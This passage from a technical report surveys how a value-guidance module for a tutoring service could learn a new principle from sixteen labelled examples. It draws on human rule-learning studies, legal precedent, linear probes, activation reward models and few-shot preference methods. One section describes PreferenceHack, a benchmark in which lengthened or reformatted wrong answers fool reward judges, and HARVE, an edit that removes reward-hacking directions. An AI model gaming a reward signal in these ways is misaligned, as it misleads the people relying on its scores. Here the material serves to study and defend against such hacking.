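When there was only one group, 72% of people applied the rule to a newcomer who resembled nobody on the island but wore the item. The middle column is calculated from the size formula with four examples. People's answers shifted in the direction the formula predicts, but much less sharply. At odds of 625 to 1, almost nobody should have applied the rule outside the group, but more than a quarter did. Partington and colleagues attribute the difference to a prior expectation that rules apply to everyone. That expectation would have to be very strong in the 20% condition and mild in the 80% condition to reproduce both figures, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

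*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) reports a later version with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted to the evidence much as adults did, while five- and six-year-olds applied the rule broadly whatever they saw. So even among people, the same examples can teach different rules to different learners.

These experiments used simple rules about an act or a ribbon. May points out that ordinary moral rules have exceptions, that other considerations can override them, and that people seldom spell out these details. He suspects that people learn them through years of experience and deliberation. Nichols himself holds that children usually learn a rule because an adult tells them the rule. People's success in learning from a few examples is therefore weak evidence that labels alone can teach the tutoring principle, which includes a condition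 about graded work.

### What language models infer from the same evidence

Language models can also generalize from a few examples, but their guesses differ from people's. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges which others from 1 to 100 belong with them. They gave 255 sets of up to four numbers to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and compared its answers with existing human data.

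Given one number, people considered both nearby numbers and rules such as "multiples of 5", while o1-mini rarely generalised beyond the number itself. The gap shrank with more examples, and with four, o1-mini matched a standard Bayesian model of the task about as closely as people did. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalised less well than o1-mini. Newer models have since surpassed all four, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests on more recent ones.

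Their results also complicate the case for the size principle. They tried a version of the Bayesian model that checks only whether each rule fits the examples, not how many numbers the rule covers. Its answers differed from people's by 0.33 (0 means identical), compared with 0.36 for the baseline model that uses the size principle. The best-fitting full model scored 0.30. For o1-mini, dropping the size principle increased the difference from 0.56 to 0.65.

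*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models labelled texts in which two features, such as sentiment and punctuation, predicted the label equally well. The models were strongly biased towards using sentiment over punctuation. Adding an instruction or using more meaningful label words could shift such biases, but strong ones were hard to overcome.

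A bias toward meaning over punctuation would help the tutor, since "gives away the answer" is closer to meaning than "ends with a question" is. It wouldn't help to separate "graded work" from "maths", because both are meaningful. SVGT's encoder may also have different biases from a language model that reads examples in a prompt, because safety labels shaped which information the encoder keeps.

### Precedents and rules in law

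Courts have long had to work out general standards from decided cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this with aligning AI, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between communicating standards by rule and by precedent. Caputo argues that rules and precedents depend on each other. People need cases to tell what counts as a vehicle under the rule "No vehicles in the park," and they need a rule to tell which facts of a case matter.

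When several rules fit the precedents equally well, a judge chooses between them by appeal to justice, policy or principle. Legal scholars disagree about how large a role these considerations play. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best justify past decisions. Cass Sunstein emphasised analogy between cases, which lets people agree on outcomes without agreeing on a theory. He later accepted that analogies need principles to determine which similarities matter.

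A precedent also carries more information than a label, because the judge gives reasons. Caputo cites *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, a US defamation case about the distinction between private and public figures. The opinion describes Gertz's position and explains which facts made him a private figure. If it had only labelled him "private", later courts would have to guess whether his job, his fame or his conduct was decisive. A module given sixteen labelled tutoring replies likewise has to guess which features of each reply determined its label.

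Caputo proposes that AI help write both rules and illustrative cases, and that people respond to both. His argument is conceptual, and the analogy to legal precedent is limited because a judge can consider a precedent's purpose, whereas a linear scorer can only adjust its weights to fit the examples.

### Building a set of sixteen

These considerations suggest a procedure for choosing the examples. It is based on the arithmetic and on research on other learners, because no published experiment appears to compare ways of choosing examples for a value-guidance module.

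The teachers should start by writing down the principle and the rival rules they most want to exclude. They then vary whatever should not affect the label, such as subject, age group and phrasing. Most examples should come in matched pairs of cases that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature that changes the label.

Matched pairs rule out irrelevant features with fewer examples, because a feature that both members of a pair share can't explain why their labels differ. In the earlier illustration, two random replies with opposite labels leave about 5,000 of the 10,000 irrelevant features as possible explanations. A matched pair that differs in only 100 of them leaves 100. A second such pair, with independent accidental differences, would leave about 0.5 on average, roughly what 15 random examples achieve.

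Other features again have to be varied deliberately, so that they don't track the difference between finished answers and hints. If every finished answer is longer than its matching hint, length could also explain every pair. Some pairs should therefore match a one-line finished answer with a paragraph-long hint, and in some the finished answer should end with a question while the hint doesn't.

The teachers might divide 16 examples like this:

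| Matched pairs | Examples | Rule they exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Same graded question; next step or finished answer; one pair each in maths, history, chemistry and French | 8 | "No finished answers in maths" |
| Same question and same finished answer; graded or ungraded work | 4 | "Never give a finished answer" |
| Same graded question, asked for the fifth time; next step or finished answer | 2 | "Hold back only at first" |
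| Graded question about making a poisonous gas; refusal or next step | 2 | "Always give the next step" |

The module can learn the condition "on graded work" only from the second row. From the last row, it learns that the old principle against harm takes priority. If the set had no such conflicts, how the module resolves them would depend on chance.

One pair of examples can show that a principle has an exception, but it can hardly show where the exception begins and ends. The English standard allows a full solution after a genuine attempt, and showing what counts as genuine would take more pairs. If the principle has many conditions, sixteen examples are probably too few, however well the teachers choose them.

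Each label should also come with a written reason, such as "bad, because the essay counts towards her mark and the reply writes it for her". *Learning social rules* argues that people improve on a rule they have learned by asking what purpose it serves, which tells them where to extend it and where to stop. SVGT's scorer cannot take a sentence as input, but the reasons could still help the teachers. A second teacher could notice when two people gave the same label on different grounds, and teachers could use the reasons to choose which pair to write next. A language model could also use the reasons to draft the principle in words.

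Model training offers a hint that explanations widen what a system learns. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which studies when training on some values carries over to others, cites work that trained models on synthetic documents about a model following its specification. The aim was to help models generalise from one part of the specification to the rest. That method changes the weights of a whole language model, so it offers little guidance on how much a reason would add to a small scorer.

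### What one wrong label costs

If all labels count equally, one wrong label among 16 makes up 6.25% of the training signal, compared with about 0.001% among the roughly 90,000 samples in the first stage of SVGT's training. Only two pairs in the table show that ungraded work is different, so a wrong label on either one also spoils half of the evidence for that condition.

If one label is wrong, a learner that must fit every label will reject the true principle. Allowing one mismatch avoids this but lets more irrelevant features fit. In the illustration with 10,000 features, on average about 0.3 irrelevant features fit all 16 labels, but about 5 fit at least 15 of them. SVGT's scorer could probably fit the wrong label along with the others, so its performance on the training examples would not reveal the error.

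Even careful teachers are likely to make mistakes. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among 16 is 56%. Using the majority label from three independent labellers cuts that chance to about 11%. Matched pairs also help, because when the two members should have opposite labels, a single error gives them the same label, which is easy to spot.

Majority voting corrects only random labelling mistakes. If two teachers think a practice test counts as graded work and a third doesn't, a majority label hides an ambiguity in the principle. The labellers should therefore work separately, compare their reasons and agree on what the principle means before anyone trains the scorer. If they still can't agree on a case, leaving it out of the 16 is better than letting one vote decide it.

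## Fitting a new value score to a frozen module

Fitting only the second scorer is the way to use the teachers' sixteen labels that takes the least compute. The frozen backbone and encoder turn each labelled reply, together with the pupil's message, into a point *z*, and the sixteen points and their labels determine *w*′ and *b*′.

The simplest recipe averages the points for replies that break the principle, averages the points for replies that follow it, and uses the difference between the two class means:

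$$w' = \bar z_{\text{break}} - \bar z_{\text{follow}}, \qquad b' = -\,w' \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar z_{\text{break}} + \bar z_{\text{follow}}\big)$$

A new reply scores above zero if its point lies closer to the average violation than to the average acceptable reply.

The usual alternative is regularised logistic regression. With *y*ᵢ equal to +1 for a violation and −1 for an acceptable reply, it chooses the scorer that minimises

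$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w' \cdot z_i + b')}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w' \rVert^2$$

The first term falls as each example moves further onto the correct side of zero, and the second penalises large weights. Sixteen points in 256 dimensions are almost always separable, so without the penalty the weights would grow indefinitely. With a heavy penalty and equal numbers of good and bad replies, the direction of *w*′ approaches that of the difference between the class means. Sixteen examples are too few to tune *λ* reliably, so a heavy penalty fixed in advance is probably the safer choice.

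Fitting the new scorer takes little computing. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, fitted a similar scorer to as many as 500 examples in under a minute on one GPU. The old scorer keeps its weights, so the module's safety scores do not change, although the steered text may.

This approach requires a value space that already separates good replies from bad ones. Even then, the number of examples limits how well the scorer can learn that separation.

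### How far sixteen examples go

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that violations and acceptable replies are equally common. In the value space, violations scatter around a point *μ* and acceptable replies around −*μ*, with independent noise of variance 1 in each of its *d* dimensions. Let *m* be the length of *μ*.

A scorer with weights *μ* would be right with probability Φ(*m*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For *m* = 1.5, this is 93%, and more data cannot improve it. If *m* is zero, the maximum accuracy is 50%.

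The teachers have to estimate *μ* from *n* examples. Half the difference between class means equals *μ* plus an error, and the squared length of that error is about *d*/*n*, because every dimension contributes its own share. The accuracy on new cases is therefore about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\sqrt{m^2 + d/n}}\right)$$

With *m* = 1.5, the formula gives these values:

| Examples in total | 256 dimensions | 8 relevant dimensions |
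|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 91% |
| 64 | 82% | 93% |
| 256 | 89% | 93% |

With 16 examples and 256 dimensions, the squared error is 16 and the squared signal is only 2.25. The fitted direction is about 70 degrees from the correct one, but it does better than guessing.

A small value space therefore helps, provided that it keeps the distinction. With the same *m*, a scorer fitted to Llama-3.2-3B's 3,072-dimensional hidden states using 16 examples would be right only 56% of the time.

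Restricting the scorer to eight relevant dimensions would help far more, but the same sixteen examples can't identify them. If *μ* were spread evenly over eight dimensions, its component in each would be 0.53. Among 256 dimensions of pure noise, the largest component arising by chance would typically be about 0.75. The dimensions that looked best would include many irrelevant ones, so choosing the right ones requires other data, such as labels for earlier principles.

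Using matched pairs reduces the number of examples needed. Two replies to the same question share much of their noise, including the subject and the pupil's phrasing, and taking the difference between them cancels the shared part. If pairs shared three quarters of the noise variance, *d*/*n* would fall to a quarter of its value, and 16 paired examples would do as well as 64 unpaired ones, at 82%.

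### What the calculation leaves out

Real noise is unlikely to be equal in every direction. If school subject moves the points much more than teaching style does, an accidental difference in subject can dominate the class means. Passing a few thousand unlabelled replies through the encoder would show which directions vary most, and the scorer could give those directions less weight.

The model also gives each class a single centre, while the tutoring principle depends on both whether the answer is finished and whether the work is graded. Suppose the value space has one direction for each. A linear scorer can add the two and set its threshold so that only finished answers on graded work count as violations, but this leaves less room for error on either. If the teachers also decided that withholding an answer on ungraded work was wrong, no linear scorer using those two directions could label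 all four combinations correctly.

Another gap is that preference research usually reports how often a scorer picks the better of two responses, while SVGT's module has to decide whether a single response scores above zero. Galatolo and Beloucif found that accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower on single responses than on pairs. The gap is similar in the simple model, where a scorer that is right about 70% of single responses would pick the better of two unrelated responses about 77% of the time.

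The formula assumes that new cases resemble the examples and that every label is correct. It can't detect a misleading feature shared by all the examples, such as length.

### What linear scorers have found in frozen models

Evidence on real models comes from linear probes that Galatolo and Beloucif fitted to the hidden states of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They used pairs of responses for which a dataset recorded a preference. With 500 labelled pairs, the probes picked the preferred response in 58% to 80% of new pairs.

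The dataset affected accuracy more than the model did. Accuracy was about 75–80% on Nectar, 60–63% on UltraFeedback and 58–62% on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF annotators agree only about 63% of the time, so a probe with 60% accuracy may be close to the best the dataset's labels allow.

Galatolo and Beloucif also used the same 500 labels to train a larger classifier, which adjusted the language model through a small set of added weights. With the smallest Qwen model, this classifier beat the probe by ten points on Nectar but scored lower on the other two datasets.

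Their test of sample size is less encouraging for a set of sixteen examples. They fitted probes to between 10 and 1,000 examples, used each probe to label a large collection of responses, and trained a language model on those labels. The trained model improved on its starting point only after about 100 examples, with the biggest rise between 250 and 500. The test measures the whole procedure and not just the probe, but the result is consistent with a scorer needing hundreds of examples when there are many dimensions.

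Alignment training can also weaken a distinction in the backbone itself. In a pretrained Llama model, preferred and rejected responses from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, had clearly different average positions. In the version with instruction and preference training, the difference was much smaller or absent. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that aligning a model with one set of preferences can erase information about others. Their evidence is mostly a comparison of average positions, so some of the information may remain in another form. Still, two of SVGT's four backbones are instruction-tuned, so the same loss could affect them.

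A language model's hidden states can contain a judgment that the model fails to express in words. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked small Qwen models whether an answer to a science question met a written criterion. They scored the judgments by macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights both labels equally and reaches 1 when every judgment is correct. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdict and 0.835 when a linear probe read the verdict from its hidden state.

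Xie and colleagues trained that probe on roughly 15,000 labels from GPT-4o. The small model had also processed the criterion before the probe read its hidden state, so the probe only had to learn to detect whether the criterion was met, while the tutoring scorer has to learn the criterion as well.

### Activation Reward Models

A few examples can also produce a score without a new scorer. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (July 2025) adapts a frozen language model to act as a reward model, which scores responses, by overwriting some of the model's internal activity with averages taken from labelled examples.

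It first turns each example into a question, such as whether a response meets the specified criterion. As the model reads the question, the method records the output of every attention head at the last token. Attention heads are units within each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For head *l*, the method stores the average output over the *n* examples:

$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_l(p_i, r_i, y_i)$$

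Here *a*ₗ is the head's output, and *p*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the prompt, response and label of example *i*.

Not every head is useful for a given criterion, so a search selects some of them. It assigns each head a probability of selection, tries random subsets, and raises the probability of heads in subsets that judge a set of validation examples well. The search runs for 600 steps. To score a new response, the method asks the question again, replaces the selected heads' outputs with their stored averages, and reads off the probability that the model answers "Yes":

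$$s(r \mid p) = P\big(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{question about } p \text{ and } r,\ \text{selected heads set to } \mu\big)$$

This avoids the value space, because the score can draw on everything the language model represents. But each score requires a pass through a full model, whereas SVGT's module reuses hidden states the backbone has already computed.

The main test was RewardBench, in which a judge must pick the better of two responses, so random guessing would score about 50%. The table shows overall accuracy for two models with about 7 billion weights each.

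| Judge | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no examples | 72.0% | 57.9% |
| Direct question, 8 examples in the prompt | 74.6% | 50.7% |
| Probability of "Yes", no examples | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Activation Reward Model | 77.2% | 68.8% |

Without examples, the probability of "Yes" is useless as a score, but overwriting the heads with the stored averages makes it outperform every other method in the table. GPT-4o still did better, at 87.6%.

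Eight examples in the prompt helped Qwen slightly and made LLaVA worse. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) similarly reports that five complete grading examples in a judge's prompt were largely ineffective for both Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

The comparison on RewardBench isn't quite even, because "few-shot" there means up to 130 examples per category, compared with eight in the prompt. However, an Activation Reward Model built on Qwen from 12 examples reached 76.1%. The search for attention heads also uses validation examples, so that result may have used more than 12 labels in total.

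Going from 12 examples to 130 added only about one point. Qwen already scored 72% with no examples, so the method seems mostly to bring out a judgment the model could nearly make already. The method would then suit the tutoring principle if the backbone knows a good deal about teaching, but these results are little evidence of how well it would work for a principle unfamiliar to the backbone.

The paper argues that few-shot scoring works best for narrow, well-specified criteria, such as safety. Its results only partly support this. On RewardBench, Qwen's largest gain over the direct question was in reasoning, from 70.6% to 78.9%. In safety, the judge with eight examples in its prompt scored 80.0%, compared with 78.0% for the Activation Reward Model.

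### PreferenceHack and its shortcut

The same paper introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark for reward hacking, in which a response earns a high score through some feature other than quality. Each text item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the incorrect answer to make it longer, put it into a structured format or give it a more positive tone, while keeping the mistake. The judge should still prefer the correct answer. Each type of bias has 80 examples for adaptation and 920 for testing.

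| Change to the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, 8 in prompt | Qwen, Activation Reward Model | LLaVA, Activation Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 3.9% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 78.4% | 49.2% |
| Structured format | 48.0% | 41.6% | 47.4% | 68.3% | 79.9% |
| Positive tone | 92.4% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Without examples, Qwen chose the longer, wrong answer almost every time. The 80 examples largely reversed this, but they raised LLaVA's accuracy only to chance.

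But the benchmark doesn't establish what the judge learned from the examples. In the length set, the wrong answer is always the one that GPT-4o-mini lengthened, both in the examples and in the test. A judge that learned to prefer the shorter answer would do very well without checking any facts. A fairer test would include correct answers that are longer than the wrong ones, as the teachers' set does when it pairs a short finished answer with a long hint.

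If a fitted scorer does turn out to depend on length, it may be possible to repair it without refitting. *HARVE* (2026) edits the final weight vector of an existing reward model, using a small set of examples that pair a good response with one that games the score. From the hidden states for these examples, it finds directions associated with reward hacking and removes the part of the weight vector that lies along them. If *v*₁ to *v*ₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted features, the new weights are

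$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (w \cdot v_j)\, v_j$$

Across eight reward models, the edit raised the rate of correct preferences on the targeted kinds of hacking by 21.1 percentage points and beat the stronger fine-tuning baseline by 13.7 points. The edit can only make a scorer ignore something, so it can't add a distinction that the representation lacks.

Other work from 2026 also keeps the large model frozen and trains a small head. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) does this partly for efficiency, and cites earlier findings that retraining only a network's last layer on less data can make it more robust. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) finds that a linear head on frozen representations of images and text makes a strong reward model. However, reward models with higher accuracy on preference benchmarks didn't always choose better among several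 outputs from the model in use. Retraining the head on checked outputs from that model improved its choice of captions while lowering its benchmark accuracy. This is another reason to label replies that the tutor's backbone actually writes.

### Too few examples, or a missing distinction?

Suppose the new scorer gets 70% of fresh cases right. The simple model allows two quite different explanations. The value space might separate the classes well (*m* = 1.5) across 256 noisy dimensions, or it might separate them poorly (*m* = 0.73) with only eight dimensions in play. Accuracy would then change with more labels as follows:

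| Examples in total | Well separated, 256 dimensions | Poorly separated, 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 70% |
| 64 | 82% | 74% |
| 256 | 89% | 76% |
| No limit | 93% | 77% |

More labels would largely fix the first module but hardly help the second. To tell the two apart, we can fit the scorer to increasing numbers of examples and see where its accuracy levels off.

The original sixteen examples can't settle the matter. In the well-separated case, their class means would lie about 8.5 units apart, but with randomly shuffled labels the distance would still be about 8.0. Holding out one matched pair at a time and testing on it is a fairer test, but with sixteen cases the result has a standard error of about 11 points.

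The diagnosis therefore needs a few hundred extra labels, even if the module will later learn from only sixteen. A language model could supply them cheaply by writing a hint and a finished answer for each of several hundred exercises, with each text labeled according to which of the two the model was told to write. Because these pairs would probably be easier to tell apart than real replies, failure on them would be strong evidence that something is missing, but success would not show that real replies can be told apart too.

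If accuracy levels off too low, the encoder may have lost the distinction. The teachers' developers could test this as Chen and colleagues did in their probe comparison, by fitting one scorer to the value space and another to the hidden states at the same layer, with the same data and training budget. If the hidden-state scorer does clearly better on familiar exercises, the backbone represents the distinction and the encoder has discarded it.

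The opposite result is harder to interpret because the hidden states have twelve times as many dimensions. If both inputs encoded the distinction equally well, with *m* = 1.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 89% for the value space and 72% for the hidden states at 256 examples. The hidden-state scorer would need about 3,000 examples to reach 89%. Its low accuracy is evidence that the backbone lacks the distinction only if adding more examples no longer improves it.

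When both scorers level off at a low accuracy, the labels are the first thing to check. If two teachers working independently agree on only three quarters of the cases, a scorer is unlikely to match either of them much more often than that. The way the system combines tokens may also be the cause. Galatolo and Beloucif could distinguish preferred from rejected responses well when they averaged hidden states over the response alone, but not when they included the prompt in the average.

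If the labels are consistent and other ways of combining tokens don't help, developers can repeat the test on the pretrained version of the same backbone. A clear separation in the pretrained model would suggest that later training weakened the distinction, as it seems to have done for the preferences in PRISM. If the pretrained model shows no clear separation either, a linear scorer with sixteen examples won't find the distinction, though a nonlinear scorer with enough labels might.

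## Training a module in advance to adapt from few examples

A scorer fitted from scratch must learn from sixteen examples both which dimensions of the value space matter and where the new principle's boundary lies. In the simple model of the previous section, knowing the eight relevant dimensions in advance raised accuracy from 70% to 91%. Labelled examples of other principles could provide that knowledge through meta-learning, in which the module trains on many small tasks, each with only a few examples, until it becomes good at learning from few examples.

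Each small task is an episode. For a value-guidance module, one could run as follows:

1. The training program picks a principle at random from a large collection, such as "don't recommend particular brands".
2. It draws a few labelled cases of that principle as support examples, along with some further cases, the query examples, whose labels it holds back.
3. The module scores the query examples, with the support examples as its only guide to the principle.
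4. The program compares the scores with the held-back labels and adjusts the module's weights to reduce the error.
5. It moves on to another principle.

As an objective, this is

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{S,\,Q \sim p}\left[\,\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} \ell\big(f_\phi(x \mid S),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here *p* is the principle, *S* its support examples and *Q* its query examples. The function *f* gives the score, *ℓ* penalises a mismatch between the score and the label *y*, and *φ* is the set of weights that all the principles share. The loss counts only the cases in *Q*, so memorising the labels in *S* does not lower it. After training, the teachers supply their own sixteen examples as *S*, and *φ* can stay fixed.

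The training principles also shape how the module generalises. If hundreds of them depend on what a reply does for the reader, and none on whether it ends with a question, the module should learn to favour the first kind of explanation when new labels fit both. The training episodes would then have given it the equivalent of a preference for "green" over "grue".

### From ten comparisons to a reward

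Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, applied this kind of training to preferences between responses. Their starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It assigns each response *y* a reward *r*(*y*) and takes the probability that someone prefers the first of two responses to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

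Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

With a single reward function for everyone, opposite preferences cancel out. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore let the reward depend on a latent variable *z*, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly and that stands for what a particular user cares about. One network, *h*₁, turns each of the user's *n* comparisons into a vector. The method averages these vectors, and a second network, *h*₂, turns the average into *z*:

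$$z = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_1\big(y_j^{+},\, y_j^{-}\big)\right), \qquad r(y \mid S) = g(y, z)$$

The user chose *y*⁺ over *y*⁻. A third network, *g*, computes the reward. Because of the averaging, the order of the comparisons makes no difference and their number can vary. Models that map a set of observations to predictions in this way are called neural processes. Adapting to a new user takes one pass through the networks, with no fitting.

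In each training episode, the model received between 0 and 10 comparisons from one simulated user and had to predict 20 choices. The first test used two types of user, who had the same tastes for half of the options and opposite tastes for the other half. Accuracy was 75% with no comparisons, 80% with one, 94% with five and 97% with ten.

The second test used UltraFeedback responses already scored for helpfulness and honesty. Half of the simulated users always chose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and Kobalczyk and colleagues kept only pairs on which the two groups disagreed. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model was right 50% of the time. With ten comparisons, the new model nearly matched models trained separately for each group. It took frozen Llama-3-8B embeddings of the responses as input, much as a value-guidance module takes hidden states.

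The same *z* can also steer the language model that writes the text. For each attention block, a small network uses *z* to compute a multiplier *γ* and a shift *β* for the block's output *o*:

$$o' = \gamma(z) \odot o + \beta(z)$$

Kobalczyk and colleagues trained these networks together with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the backbone's weights changed during this training but stay fixed when the system adapts to a new user. They tested the adapted model by checking which of two existing responses it favoured, which is weaker evidence than testing the text it writes.

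Their analysis of which comparisons are informative applies directly to the tutor. If a response that is more helpful is always more honest too, no number of comparisons can reveal which quality the user wants. For two equally likely rules that disagree on a share *c* of all pairs, a perfect learner that sees *n* random pairs with correct labels picks the wrong rule with probability

$$\frac{(1-c)^n}{2}$$

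Kobalczyk and colleagues derive the error for a single comparison, and the result extends to *n* comparisons because one conflicting pair is enough to tell the two principles apart. If 25% of comparisons are conflicting (*c* = 25%), the error is 37.5% after one comparison and about 3% after ten. If *c* is 2%, the error is still 36% after sixteen. "Never give a finished answer" and "never give one on graded work" disagree only about ungraded work, which may be rare in the logs of a homework service. The matched pairs on graded and ungraded work are included to raise *c*.

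The training episodes need conflicting pairs too. A model trained on data with 50% conflicting pairs adapted significantly worse than models trained with 75% or 100%.

All of these tests involved values from the training data. Further experiments added truthfulness and users who wanted a blend of two or three qualities, but the comparisons still only had to indicate which known value or mixture a user wanted. This is reweighting, the second kind of adaptation described at the start.

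### Borrowing structure from other users

Reward factorisation makes the reweighting explicit. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the reward of user *u* as

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

This has the same form as the sum of candour and gentleness in the first section, but nobody names the *J* base scores *φ*ⱼ. The method learns them from many users' choices and then keeps them fixed. For a new user, it estimates only the weights *λ*, using regularised logistic regression.

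After each answer, it also selects the next question by finding the pair of responses on which its prediction could be furthest wrong, given the remaining uncertainty about the weights. This reduces the number of questions to between 10 and 20. With simulated users, five answers were enough to outperform a single reward model used for everyone. In a study with real people, participants preferred GPT-4o's adapted responses to its default ones 67% of the time. Teachers could choose their examples in the same way, by labelling the replies for which the module's predictions are least certain.

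Later comparisons suggest that the gains depend heavily on whose preferences the method has to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a probability distribution and weights each base score by how close that distribution is to the score's own, which is shared across users. For new simulated users with very diverse tastes, the method picked the preferred response 95.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single common reward model. For new users from PRISM, who are real people, the figures were 61.6% and 60.2%. Three other methods that adapt to the user scored between 58.8% and 60.8% on PRISM, and two of them did worse than the common reward model, which does not adapt.

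The number of examples mattered less than might be expected. Lee and colleagues gave each method between one and nine comparisons per PRISM user, and their largest lead over the best competitor, 1.9%, came with just one. Their method also reports how uncertain it is about a user, which might tell teachers when to label more cases. But it combines the uncertainty of separate comparisons by the formula

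$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

and computes each *σ*ᵢ from one comparison alone. The total therefore falls with every example, even when two examples contradict each other. If the teachers disagreed about what counts as graded, this number wouldn't reveal it.

Like a scorer on the value space, factorisation can't distinguish a hint from a finished answer if every base score is the same for both. Lee and colleagues also restrict the weights to positive numbers that add up to 1, so their method can reduce the influence of a base score that rewards completeness but can't turn it into a penalty, as a ban on finished answers might require. Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights, which removes the second limitation but not the first.

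In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train a language model without separate scores. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts a user's labelled comparisons into the model's prompt and trains the model, over many users, to favour the response that the same user would choose on a new question. For comparison, they also trained a model with the objective of Group Preference Optimization (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as effective on multiple-choice surveys but not validated for open-ended answers.

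The main test used 1,500 simulated people of different ages, genders and locations. An automated judge compared each method's responses with those of the original Llama 3.2 3B model.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no special training | 63.2% |
| Training in the style of Group Preference Optimization | 62.8% |
| Ordinary preference training, no personal information | 72.4% |
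| Few-shot preference optimisation | 82.6% |
| The same, with an inferred description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the true description | 90.9% |

Ordinary training that ignored who was asking achieved about two thirds of the method's gain over 50%. The remaining ten points better measure what the method learned from the examples. On a separate task, writing reviews, its win rate for types of user seen in training was 78.4% with four examples and 80.4% with eight. For users who fell between those types, the rates were 71.3% and 73.6%.

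The version that infers a description would be useful to the tutor's teachers because they could read the description. If it were "withholds answers in maths", they would know that their examples had taught the wrong rule. Training this version requires a true description for each training user, which is easy to provide when the users are invented.

In a study with 50 real people, the adapted responses beat those of the original model 68% of the time. Singh and colleagues limited this study and their main experiments to harmless subjects, such as travel recommendations, because adapting to people's values could reinforce their biases. However, they also report benefits on PRISM, which includes questions about values.

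They also found that the training tasks had to be both diverse and consistent. Asking a model for several viewpoints before it wrote its responses, and using more than one model, reduced the average similarity between responses to a question from 0.94 to 0.71. Vague user descriptions caused contradictory labels, so the researchers had GPT-4o add details until a description settled each choice. The entropy of the labels, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13, where a coin flip would give 0.69. Training principles would need similar clarification, since "be respectful" leaves far more cases undecided than "don't use a customer's first name".

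### Scoring against named values

The methods so far infer what matters from choices. Another approach names the values in advance and uses examples only to show what a high or low score looks like. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with few-shot comparative regression, which needs no training. A language model reads the definition of a value, such as care, and five scored examples. It then gives its reasons and a score for each candidate response. After the model has done this for every value, the method selects the response whose scores are closest to a target profile.

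Adams and colleagues built two benchmarks from existing data. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains replies to morally contentious questions, annotated for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. HelpSteer2 contains responses rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A method must choose the response that best fits a given profile, which may specify low fairness or high verbosity. The table shows average accuracy over a sample of profiles, where random choice would be right about half the time.

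| Model and method | Moral Integrity Corpus | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, profile described in the prompt | 55.1% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3B, comparative regression | 58.1% | 59.0% |
| Llama 70B, profile described in the prompt | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B, comparative regression | 58.9% | 68.4% |

In a test over all possible profiles, adding the examples raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.9 points. When Adams and colleagues instead described the profile in the prompt and added five examples of correct choices, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. The method also needs more than five labelled cases, because it picks the five most similar from a set of 296 for one benchmark and 500 for the other.

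The tutoring service could define "gives away the answer to graded work" as a value and ask for a score near zero. The method would then rely mainly on the written definition, with examples to mark the scale. Adams and colleagues say their method accepts any attribute a user defines, but they tested it on the eleven above.

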